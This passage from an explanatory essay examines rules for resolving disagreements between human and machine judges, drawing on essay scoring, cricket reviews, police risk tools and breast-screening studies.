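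*Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) argued for including the machine's score in the GRE result too. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* describes a rule of that kind. The essay gets the average of the human and machine scores if they "closely agree", and the average of two human scores if they don't.

The threshold matters because averaging can hide a serious scoring error. In an experiment that Zhang recounts, researchers tried to fool an early version of e-rater. One long essay repeated several paragraphs 37 times, and e-rater gave it the highest score while human raters gave it the lowest. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average would have been 3.5, a respectable score even though the essay was worthless. ETS has since fixed this fault. Small gaps are mostly noise, which averaging reduces, but a gap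 of five points means that either the human raters or the machine made a serious error.

Some gaps arise only because the human and the machine use the scale differently. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score essays from the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for future teachers. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4's median score was a point higher than the human's for essays that humans scored 1, 2 or 3, and a point lower for those they scored 6. A half-point threshold would send many of these essays to a second human, but ETS could rescale GPT-4's scores instead.

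The same study measured how closely various scores matched those of a second human. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Score compared with the second human's | TOEFL | GRE | Praxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| e-rater | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Average of first human and e-rater | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Average of first human and GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
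| Average of e-rater and GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Averaging helped most on the TOEFL, where the humans agreed least with each other. On Praxis, the humans agreed very closely and GPT-4 did badly, so including its score made the result worse. This is what one would expect from the formula for averages. The samples were small (123 to 275 essays) and GPT-4 is now old, so the table is more useful for showing when averaging works than for judging current systems. Casabianca and colleagues also warn that a machine can agree with human raters for inappropriate reasons.

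ETS's current documents give little detail about how it combines scores. *Interpreting Your GRE® Scores*, the 2026–27 guide, mentions that essays also receive an e-rater score but gives no threshold or rule for combining the scores. For the TOEFL, *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) describes a process in which an AI and a human evaluate every response, and a second human reviews any response on which they disagree.

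ETS introduced a new version of the TOEFL in January 2026. *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (ETS, 2026) states that ETS's AI engine scores the writing and speaking responses, and that human ratings are used to train and oversee it. Human raters score responses when the engine's confidence is low or it runs into difficulty, and they regularly review a random sample, according to *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025).

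The engine's low confidence therefore seems to have replaced the gap between human and machine scores as the main reason for calling in a person. This saves a lot of human reading, but it may miss errors that the old rule would have caught. If the engine is confident but wrong about an essay full of repeated paragraphs, for example, a person would find the error only through the random checks.

Manna reports that the engine's writing scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of two human ratings, while the two humans' ratings correlated at 0.85 with each other. For speaking, the figures were 0.89 and 0.96. The comparison slightly favours the engine because an average of two ratings is less noisy than one person's rating.

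### Weighing yes-or-no votes

Averaging does not work directly for yes-or-no answers, but an organisation can add up weighted votes. If a judge is right with probability *p*, the best weight for that judge's vote is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This follows from the odds calculation used earlier for disagreements. A "yes" from someone who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4, and a "no" divides them by 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the answer with the larger total is more probable. The calculation assumes the judges are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each judge is as accurate on "yes" cases as on "no" cases.

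With natural logarithms, a human who is 80% accurate gets a weight of 1.39 and a machine that is 90% accurate gets 2.20. If they disagree, the machine always wins, because with two voters and fixed weights the larger weight always prevails. How large the weights are starts to matter with a third voter. For example, two such humans have a combined weight of 2.77 and can outvote the machine.

A vote between one human and one machine can still produce a compromise if the weight of the machine's vote changes with the machine's confidence. The human's judgment then stands whenever that confidence is below the human's accuracy.

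### Cricket's "umpire's call"

A *margin rule* keeps the human's decision unless the machine's result clearly contradicts it. The best-known example comes from cricket. A batter can be out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits the batter's leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three posts behind the batter. The umpire judges where the ball would have gone, and if a player asks for a review, a tracking system predicts this too.

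If the system predicts that at least half of the ball would have hit the stumps, the batter is out, provided the other conditions are met. If it predicts a complete miss, the batter is not out. If less than half of the ball would have hit, the result is "umpire's call" and the original decision stands.

Two identical balls can therefore produce opposite results. In 2021 India's captain, Virat Kohli, complained that this caused confusion and argued that a ball hitting the stumps should be out. The International Cricket Council, the sport's governing body, reviewed the rule that year and kept it. Its cricket committee argued that reviews exist to correct clear errors, that umpires should remain the decision-makers on the field, and that the tracking system only makes a prediction. In 2024 England's captain, Ben Stokes, called for the rule to be abolished.

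Prediction error is a good reason to have a margin, but it doesn't show that the margin should be half a ball. If accuracy were all that mattered, the margin would end where the system becomes more likely to be right than the umpire. Half a ball is about 3.6 centimetres. If the system usually predicts the path to within one centimetre, it is very likely to be right long before half of the ball is over the line. Umpires probably also find these balls the hardest to judge, which is another reason for a narrower margin. A margin this wide is easier to defend as a way of preserving the umpire's authority than as a way of improving accuracy.

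A clinic could apply the same idea to a scan and keep the radiologist's reading unless the software is more than, say, 90% confident of the opposite. Since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, the clinic could require less confidence for the software to add an alarm than to cancel one.

### Acting on either alarm, or only on both

If the machine reports only "yes" or "no", it can disagree with a human in only two ways, and the organisation can settle each with a "yes" or a "no". If the organisation always accepts an answer they agree on, it has four possible rules. Two are "human prevails" and "machine prevails". The other two are compromises, which are to act if *either* says "yes" and to act only if *both* do.

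The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the same choice in 1986 for organisations that accept or reject projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval at every level. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, as when an entrepreneur can try a second bank after the first refuses. Suppose every evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, independently of the others. A polyarchy of two approves 96% of the good projects and 36% of the bad ones, while a hierarchy of two approves 64% and 4%. Berger and colleagues explain that the better structure depends on how serious each type of error is. They also cite research finding that polyarchies lead organisations to try more new options.

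A medical example shows how large the differences can be. Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening clinic and 100 of them are ill. The doctor has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the machine has 85% and 90%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prevails | 80 | 20 | 495 |
| Machine prevails | 85 | 15 | 990 |
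| Either raises the alarm | 97 | 3 | 1,436 |
| Both raise the alarm | 68 | 32 | 50 |

The "both" rule makes the fewest errors in total, 82 compared with 515 for the doctor alone, but it misses almost a third of the patients. The "either" rule misses only three, but the clinic has to follow up about 1,530 people instead of 575.

Switching from "both" to "human prevails" finds 12 more patients but adds 445 false alarms, or about 37 for each extra patient. Switching from there to "either" finds another 17 patients and adds about 940 false alarms, or about 55 for each. The clinic should therefore use "both" if a miss is less than 37 times as harmful as a false alarm, "human prevails" if it is between 37 and 55 times as harmful, and "either" above that. "Machine prevails" is never the best rule here. Debevoise & Plimpton recommend "either" when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, which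 in this example means at least 55 times as harmful.

Overlapping errors weaken both compromises. In the extreme case, the doctor catches none of the patients the machine misses, and the machine repeats all of the doctor's false alarms. The "either" rule then matches the machine alone, and the "both" rule matches the doctor alone. A real clinic would probably fall somewhere between this extreme and the table, and should count how often the two err together before choosing a rule.

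The clinic can also adjust the machine's alarm threshold to suit the rule. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the machine's sensitivity to 50% but raises its specificity to 99%. The machine would be a poor screening tool on its own, but under the "either" rule, it and the doctor together find 90 patients, with 589 false alarms. That is 10 more patients than the doctor finds alone, with about 9 extra false alarms for each additional patient.

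These figures assume that the doctor judges the same way under every rule. But tennis officials changed their calls once a machine could reverse them, and doctors may judge differently if they know software will also check each scan. Some breast-screening programmes use the "either" rule only to choose which mammograms get a further reading, so that they don't act on every alarm.

"Either" and "both" can describe the same arrangement, depending on which action is meant. A car with an alcohol interlock starts only if both the driver and the device allow it, so either can stop it from starting.

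### Overrides in one direction

A *one-way rule* lets the human change the machine's result in one direction only. Spanish police have used such a rule in VioGén, a system that assesses the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire and the software calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. When the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, audited VioGén in 2022, the system had five levels, from negligible to extreme, and officers could raise the level but not lower it.

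If the officer always raised the level when her own assessment was higher, the result would be the higher of the two assessments. This is the "either" rule applied to five levels instead of two. It can correct dangerous underestimates but leaves overestimates in place. The Allegheny County software fault offers some support for giving officers this power. Workers there were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores.

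Eticas reported that Spanish officers left the calculated level unchanged in about 95% of cases. In 2024, *The New York Times* reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women. VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. These figures are a reason to doubt that the power to raise a level provides much protection. They don't show how often officers should have intervened, because they leave out the many women with low ratings who came to no further harm.

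The weakness may arise because the officer sees the software's rating before giving her own. To raise a low rating, she has to contradict the software and create more work for colleagues, while leaving it alone takes no effort. The police could instead have her record her own rating before the software shows its result, and then apply the higher of the two automatically. This would produce more high ratings, so with a fixed number of officers, each woman with a high rating would get less protection.

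The opposite rule suits decisions where a false accusation is the greater danger. A benefits office could let caseworkers clear claims that software flags as fraudulent, but not flag additional ones. It would then pursue a claim only if the software flagged it and a caseworker agreed.

### When the middle is worse than either end

If a driver steers left around an obstacle and the car's software steers right, averaging the two sends the car straight into it. The aircraft over Überlingen had a similar problem, because averaging "climb" and "descend" means staying level, on a collision course.

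Averaging is safe if the harm grows at least in proportion to the distance from the right answer. Acting on the average then does no more expected harm than choosing between the two answers by coin toss. This condition roughly holds for house prices but fails for the obstacle, where both answers are good and the one between them is fatal, so a coin toss would be much better than an average.

If a doctor and a machine agree that a patient needs a drug but suggest 4 and 6 milligrams, 5 may be a sensible dose. But if they disagree about whether an infection is bacterial, one may recommend a full dose of antibiotics and the other none. Half a dose could be too weak to cure the infection while still causing side effects and encouraging resistance. Dr Parker's short course of blood thinners was also a compromise, but she chose it after considering how it would affect her patient, which a formula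 for splitting the difference does not take into account.

A clinic can often avoid the problem by averaging probabilities instead of actions. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that the infection is bacterial and the machine thinks there is an 80% chance. The average is 55%, so if the clinic treats whenever the chance exceeds 40%, the patient gets the full dose. This also works for the swerving car, which can combine two estimates of which side is clearer and then steer fully to that side.

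### Exaggerating to move the average

Averaging also gives people a reason to misreport. Suppose a rater believes an essay deserves a 4 and expects the machine to give it a 3. If the final score is a simple average, she can get a 4 by reporting a 5. In general, to reach a final score of *x* when the machine gives *m*, she reports 2*x* − *m*. She has a reason to exaggerate more if her score counts for less. With only a third of the weight, she has to report 3*x* − 2*m*, which here is 6.

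A rater paid to score strangers' essays may not care enough to do this, but a manager choosing staff or a doctor worried about a patient might. The damage can also last because, as Zhang notes, scoring programs generally learn from human-graded essays and can inherit the graders' biases. If raters inflate their scores to offset a harsh machine, the next version may learn to be too generous.

Having people answer before they see the machine's result makes it harder for them to adjust for it exactly, but a rater who knows that the program gives short essays low scores can still anticipate a low score. Limiting the gap allowed between the two scores is more effective, because an exaggerated score is then more likely to bring in a second human. In labour disputes, final-offer arbitration discourages exaggeration by requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's proposal unchanged.

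In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin published another solution: use the middle value instead of the average. Two answers have no middle value, so the organisation adds a fixed number. Suppose that number is 3.5, the machine gives a 3 and the rater believes in a 4. The middle value is 3.5, and it stays 3.5 if she reports a 5 or a 6. She gains nothing by exaggerating, provided she always prefers a result closer to her own view. However, the fixed number contains no information about the essay, so the organisation gives up some accuracy to get honest answers.

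## A second human decides

Unlike a rule fixed in advance, a second human can review the case and may notice something that neither answer reflects. The review takes that person's time and delays the decision for whoever is waiting.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

The simplest version of this procedure is Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree. A human and a machine judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second human decides without seeing either answer.

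On a yes-or-no question, this procedure amounts to a majority vote among two humans and a machine, except that the second human votes only when the first human and the machine disagree. At least one human therefore always approves the outcome.

Suppose each human is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and all three judge independently. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways.

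| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| First human and machine both right | *hm* |
| First human right, machine wrong, second human right | *h*(1 − *m*)*h* |
| First human wrong, machine right, second human right | (1 − *h*)*mh* |

These add up to an accuracy of *h*(*m* + *D*), where *D* is the disagreement rate. The average number of human judgments per case is 1 + *D*, because the first human judges every case and the second judges only the disputed ones.

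With humans who are 80% accurate and a machine that is 90% accurate, these formulas give the figures reported earlier: the tree is right 92.8% of the time, and a majority vote among three humans 89.6%. In general, the tree's lead over the three humans is

2*h*(1 − *h*)(*m* − *h*),

so the tree is ahead whenever the machine is more accurate than a single human. If the machine and the humans are equally accurate, the tree and the three-human vote are too, but the tree needs exactly one human judgment fewer per case.

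The humans also limit how accurate the tree can be. Even with a perfect machine, the tree in this example would be right only 96% of the time, because in the other 4% of cases both humans would be wrong and would outvote the machine. But the humans also protect the organisation if the machine breaks down. If a fault reduced the machine to guessing, the tree would be right 80% of the time, as often as one human working alone, while an organisation that always followed the machine would be right only half the time. Someone would probably also notice the fault, because disagreements would rise from 26% to 50% of cases.

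### Six datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on judgments that other researchers had collected. For each case, they tried every pair of humans with the machine's answer in between and recorded how often the tree was right. They did the same for groups of three humans who voted.

| Task | Human judges | Cases | Machine | Tree's lead over three humans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, magnified images | 157 dermatologists | 100 | Image classifier | 10.4 |
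| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 145 dermatologists | 100 | Image classifier | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 132 online participants | 54 | Video classifier | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest | 400 online participants | 1,000 | Simple statistical formula | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, 1st set | 111 online participants | 52 | Statistical forecasting model | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, 2nd set | 500 online participants | 422 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

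The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the three-person vote. It even beat votes among 15 people in all six datasets. The researchers had set each machine's alarm threshold to the level that worked best for the tree, which could have inflated its results, but the results barely changed when they chose the threshold using some cases and tested it on others.

The machine alone was nevertheless more accurate than the tree in every dataset, including the rearrest data, where it was only slightly better than one person. The cause is shared errors, which lead the second human to side with the first when the first is wrong. In the earlier example of shared errors, the second human is right in 85% of the disputes that the first human got right, but in only 60% of those that the machine got right, because those cases have already misled one person.

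The researchers measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the five datasets where two humans resembled each other more than a human resembled the machine, the gap ranged from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.70 for the first set of forecasts. This similarity harms a three-human vote more than it harms the tree, because all three people may make the same mistake. If humans are similar enough to each other, the tree can beat their vote even when the machine is slightly less accurate than they are.

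The study is therefore good evidence for replacing a panel of humans with the tree, but not for choosing the tree over a machine that the organisation could allow to decide. The case for choosing the tree over the machine is probably even weaker with newer machines, because each improvement helps the tree less than it helps the machine. Berger and colleagues defend the tree partly because AI systems can fail unexpectedly. The example of the guessing machine suggests that the tree does protect against such failures, but these datasets can't show how much that protection is worth because their machines were working normally.

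### Tie-breakers compared with advised humans

Most organisations don't let the machine decide, so the more practical comparison is with AI as an advisor. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using ten datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting rearrest.

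The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but pooling in effect gives every case equal weight, and more than half of the cases come from the rearrest data, where the gain was 5.8 points. A plain average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points, and in four datasets the results were consistent with no gain.

When the AI's advice contradicted a person's own judgment, the person usually stuck to that judgment. Advised people adopted the advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Independent tie-breakers were more likely to side with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They sided with it in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong.

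On average across the datasets, the AI disagreed with the human and was right in about 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13%. These figures allow a rough estimate of *q*, the share of disagreements that each procedure resolves correctly.

| Procedure | Resolved correctly when the AI is right (of 21) | Resolved correctly when the AI is wrong (of 13) | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human never changes their mind | 0 | 13 | 38% |
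| Advised human decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 52% |
| Independent tie-breaker decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 62% |
| Machine prevails | 21 | 0 | 62% |

This figure is calculated from rounded averages rather than reported by the researchers, and the balance varies between datasets. It suggests that advised people did little better than a coin toss, and that tie-breakers did about as well as letting the machine prevail, which needs no extra person. But where advised people were already more accurate than the AI, the tree beat the AI by a wider margin than the advised people did.

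The tie-breakers were also not much better than advised people at telling a right AI from a wrong one. Advised people ended up with the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. Tie-breakers chose it 71% and 53% of the time, a gap of 18 points. The main difference is that tie-breakers sided with the AI far more often, and the AI was usually right.

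An organisation might therefore get some of the benefit more cheaply by persuading advised people to accept the AI's answer more often. In the hotel-review data, where the AI was 87% accurate and people were barely better than chance, Berger and colleagues calculate that this alone would have matched or beaten the tree. This approach would be a bad one where people judge better than the AI.

People advised by the AI were usually less accurate than the tree even when they saw explanations of the AI's reasoning. Four of the datasets included groups who saw explanations, such as highlighted words or marked areas of an image. The tree was more accurate than these groups in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three in which it was less accurate all came from the hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker was little better than a coin flip.

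How much the tree helps also depends on who breaks the tie. The researchers divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. With a tie-breaker from the top third, people in the bottom third did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice, and people in the top third did 5.6 points better. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, everyone did 1 to 3 points worse in the tree than with advice. Disagreements arose in 20% to 49% of cases, so an organisation can let junior staff judge everything and save its experts for the disputes. Part of the tree's gain over advice comes from having more accurate people decide the hard cases.

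### Arbitration in British breast screening

The people in these two studies judged cases without knowing of any dispute, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. A real tie-breaker usually knows that a case is disputed and often sees what the others thought.

In British breast screening, two readers have long examined each woman's mammograms, with an arbitration panel settling their disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a Google AI system replaces the second reader.

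The study used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. In the human arm, the original decisions of both readers stood. In the AI arm, the AI's decision replaced the second reader's. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it across both arms. They saw both readers' opinions in the human arm, and the first reader's opinion alongside the AI's marked images in the AI arm. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other also sends cases in which both readers want to recall the woman for tests.

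The researchers had 39 months of follow-up, so they could count cancers that nobody found at the original screening. In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two humans: before | Two humans: after | Human and AI: before | Human and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
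| Sensitivity, cancers found between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% is by construction, because the original readers' decisions led to those diagnoses. Overall sensitivity is low because half of the cancers were found only later.

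Before arbitration, the human and the AI together flagged many more of the later cancers than two humans did. Arbitration removed almost all of that advantage, and the remaining 1.2-point difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. As intended, arbitration also cleared healthy women who had been flagged. Specificity in the AI arm rose by more than 8 points and ended slightly above that of the human arm.

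With the AI, the number of ordinary readings fell by 50%, or 46% after allowing for women whose mammograms it could not process, such as those with breast implants. But arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the other. The researchers estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Applying that assumption directly to the counts gives a reduction of about a third. Even so, the AI could move the bottleneck from reading to arbitration at a centre short of senior readers.

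### The 93 dismissed cancers

The arbitrators overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were found between screenings, and 52 at the next screening, about three years later. So for most of the 93, the arbitrators were looking at images taken long before the diagnosis, when the signs were faint or perhaps absent. The original readers had usually not acted on these images either.

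The AI also often pointed to the wrong place. Expert radiologists had marked the site of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these women, the AI marked only areas without cancer. In another 20, it marked the cancer but also somewhere else, and in 24 it marked only the cancer. The other four women each had several cancers, of which the AI marked one. If an arbitrator examines a wrongly marked area, finds it harmless and clears the woman, the arbitrator has judged that area correctly, but the decision is still recorded as a missed cancer.

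Earlier mammograms were another reason to overrule the AI. The arbitrators could compare a woman's images with those from her previous screening, which the AI did not use. A suspicious area that has not changed in three years is usually harmless. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. Where earlier images existed, the arbitrators said the images had changed the decision in about two thirds of cases. These images are real private information of the broken-leg type, although here they sometimes misled the arbitrators.

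The arbitrators' general experience of the AI gave them little reason to trust a doubtful alarm. The AI flagged 3,124 healthy women who went to arbitration, and the arbitrators cleared 2,307 of them. Even counting the 93 cancers they wrongly cleared, they were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled the AI's alarm. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options. More than half said it raised too many alarms about calcifications, which are small and often harmless deposits of calcium.

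The arbitrators were right 96% of the time, but that does not prove they set the best threshold for recall. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each cancer they dismissed. If a missed cancer is more than 25 times as harmful as a needless recall, recalling all of these women would have been better. But recall would not have found all 93 cancers. The ratio is about 48 to 1 if we count only the 48 women in whom the AI correctly marked at least one cancer.

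The arbitrators also seem to have discounted the AI more than they discounted colleagues. Of the later cancers that at least one of two human readers had flagged, 41% were still recalled after arbitration, compared with 25% in the AI arm. The AI's misplaced marks and the faintness of the extra cancers it flagged could explain much of this gap, so it isn't clear evidence of prejudice.

In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, Xi and Golden (2026) respond to the dismissed cancers by calling for work on experts' trust in the AI and on explaining its results. Greater trust alone would bring back many of the needless recalls. Some of the changes Warren and colleagues suggest would help arbitrators tell correct alarms from false ones. The AI could take earlier mammograms into account, mark fewer harmless areas, and show how confident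 it is about each mark.

### Extra reviews when only the AI raises the alarm

A screening service can also keep both human readers and add another review only for cases that the AI flags and they do not. The service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, did this in 2023 for the GEMINI study of 10,889 women, as de Vries, Lip and colleagues report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026). Nobody saw the AI's opinion until the two usual readers had reached a decision, with a third settling any disagreement. If they had decided against recall but the AI had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers looked at her images again with the AI's marks on the screen.

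This happened in 1,345 cases, about one in eight. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. In four of the 11, the usual readers had already sent the case to arbitration and decided against recall. Seven of the cancers were invasive, and the other four were early growths confined to the milk ducts.

The readers settled 63% of the reviews within 30 seconds and recalled fewer than 1% of the women in that group. Among the 16 reviews that took more than two minutes, they recalled five women. The most common reason for dismissing an alarm, given in just over half of cases, was no notable change from earlier mammograms. Even if every review took the longest time in its band and involved three people, the service used only about five hours of senior readers' time for each extra cancer detected.

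One recall in five led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the centre's usual rate, so the readers weren't recalling women just to be safe. The researchers could not yet tell how many cancers the readers had dismissed, because they did not have the three years of follow-up that revealed the 93 in London.

In a simulation, de Vries and colleagues combined these extra reviews with having the AI replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman needed no recall. The service would still find the 11 extra cancers, and it would need 31% fewer human readings if one person did each extra review, 25% fewer with two people, and 19% fewer with three. The live study used two or three people, so 19% to 25% is the safer estimate.

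A German study of 15,356 women also found extra cancers, but with about 15 extra recalls for each one, compared with five in Grampian. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added cases flagged by the AI to the meeting at which radiologists discuss suspicious mammograms. The meeting considered 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, and the programme recalled 838 women instead of 689 and found 115 cancers instead of 105. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, but all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly, and the researchers acknowledge that some such tumours might never have caused harm.

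The two studies used different AI systems, so they can't show whether Grampian's separate review by senior readers explains its lower number of recalls. Both show that a second look can find cancers that two people have missed. The London arbitrators were no less skilled, but the AI had replaced a reader in London, so its alarms had to catch what that reader would have noticed.

### What to tell the second human

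The tie-breaker in the hybrid confirmation tree knows nothing about the earlier judgments, while the arbitrators in London, Grampian and Germany saw the AI's marks. An organisation has to decide whether to tell the tie-breaker that the case is disputed, what each side concluded and why, and which opinion came from the machine.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), tests the last of these. Four radiologists at a French hospital reviewed mammograms from 220 women, on which a first reader had already marked suspicious areas. The first reader was the AI in a random half of cases and one of five radiologists in the rest. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell the reviewers which it was.

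Reviewers who knew whether the AI or a colleague had read first corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% for those who did not know. Reviewers were also better at correcting the AI's errors than those of colleagues. Among equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had gone first.

This scepticism had a drawback, because the reviewers dismissed 13 correct alarms from the AI and none from their colleagues. Concealing the source would hardly have prevented this, because in six of the 13 cases the reviewers did not know that the AI had made the mark. They may have guessed the source, or the AI's marks may have been less convincing. Final accuracy was also lower when the AI read first (81%) than when radiologists did (85%), because the AI raised more false alarms and the reviewers did not remove them all. For example,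 they recognised 63% of its false alarms about large calcifications but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

The experiment was small. More than a third of the women had cancer, so the reviewers were probably more alert than they would be in a normal clinic. The reviewers also had no earlier mammograms to consult. Most importantly, they reviewed every case after a single reading, whereas a tie-breaker sees two conflicting opinions. The result supports telling a reviewer whose work she is checking, but it is weaker evidence about what to tell someone who must choose between a colleague and a machine.

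The reason to tell the tie-breaker nothing is to keep her judgment independent. Her judgment adds most when it doesn't repeat someone else's, and people who see an opinion first tend to stay close to it. She may also prefer to agree with a colleague she knows. If she always agreed, the organisation would be following the "human prevails" rule and paying a second person to confirm it. Lehnen and colleagues kept the AI's results from radiologists during their first reading for a similar reason, although those at the consensus meeting saw everything.

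Complete blindness has drawbacks too. About 7% of the cases that went to arbitration in London were cancers, compared with 1.6% among all the women in the study. A tie-breaker who mistakes a disputed case for a routine one will be too slow to suspect cancer. She also has to search the whole image, while a reader who can see the AI's mark can check one area within seconds. If that reader knows that the AI ignores earlier mammograms, she can also look for the mistakes this is likely to cause.

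An organisation can get most of both benefits by controlling what the tie-breaker sees first. It could tell her only that the case is disputed and have her record a judgment, then show her both opinions, with any marks and reasons, and let her change her mind. Warren and colleagues did part of this. Their arbitrators had to look at the current and earlier images before seeing the other opinions, but the study recorded only a final decision. Keeping both judgments would show whether seeing the opinions makes her more accurate. If it doesn't, the organisation should act on her first judgment.

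An organisation that tells the arbitrator which opinion is the machine's should also tell her how often the machine has been right in similar disputes. In Grampian, fewer than 1% of the alarms that only the AI raised led to a cancer diagnosis. An arbitrator who knows this will rightly expect to dismiss most of them, but she also needs to learn which ones she was wrong to dismiss. Arbitrators find out within weeks whether a woman they recalled has cancer. If they clear a woman and a cancer appears years later, they may never hear about it unless the clinic sends them the result.

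## A second machine decides

A second machine can examine a disputed case within seconds and usually costs far less than a second person. An organisation can use one in four ways. In a *rerun*, the system that disagreed with the human judges the case again. The organisation can instead ask a *second system* that works differently. A *machine judge* reads the reasons on both sides and decides which side is right. With a *disagreement alarm*, two machines judge every case, and a human decides any case where they disagree.

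Rerunning the machine or consulting a second system adds a vote, but that vote is useful only if it can differ from the first machine's when the first machine is wrong. Most image classifiers always give the same output for the same image, so a rerun settles every dispute in the machine's favour. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so its answer may change on a rerun. If it does, the model's probabilities for the two answers were probably close, which is a reason to give the human's judgment more weight. A repeated answer may still be wrong, because the model can make the same mistake twice.

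### How much copying a tie-breaker can afford

In the earlier example of a human who is 80% accurate and a machine that is 90% accurate, an independent second machine that is also 90% accurate resolves 90% of the disagreements correctly. Suppose instead that it copies the first machine with probability *a* and otherwise judges independently. When it copies, it is right in only 69% of the disagreements, like the first machine, so

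*q* = 0.69*a* + 0.90(1 − *a*).

Overall accuracy falls steadily from 95.4% when *a* is 0 to 90% when *a* is 1. When *a* is about 0.48, the second machine is no better than an independent human who is right 80% of the time. When *a* is 1, the rule is equivalent to "machine prevails".

Copying is again only a way to represent shared errors. If the two machines are equally accurate, *a* equals the correlation between their errors, which researchers can measure.

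A cheaper tie-breaker can be the better choice even if it is less accurate. If an error costs 1,000, a second machine is worth 208 × (1 − *a*) per disagreement compared with letting the first machine prevail, and an independent second human is worth 108. At a correlation of *a* = 0.6, the second machine is worth 83, so it is the better choice if the human's review costs at least 25 more than the machine's.

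### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority's answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

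Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threat that calls for an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on another million. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

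Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The programmers had worked separately, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

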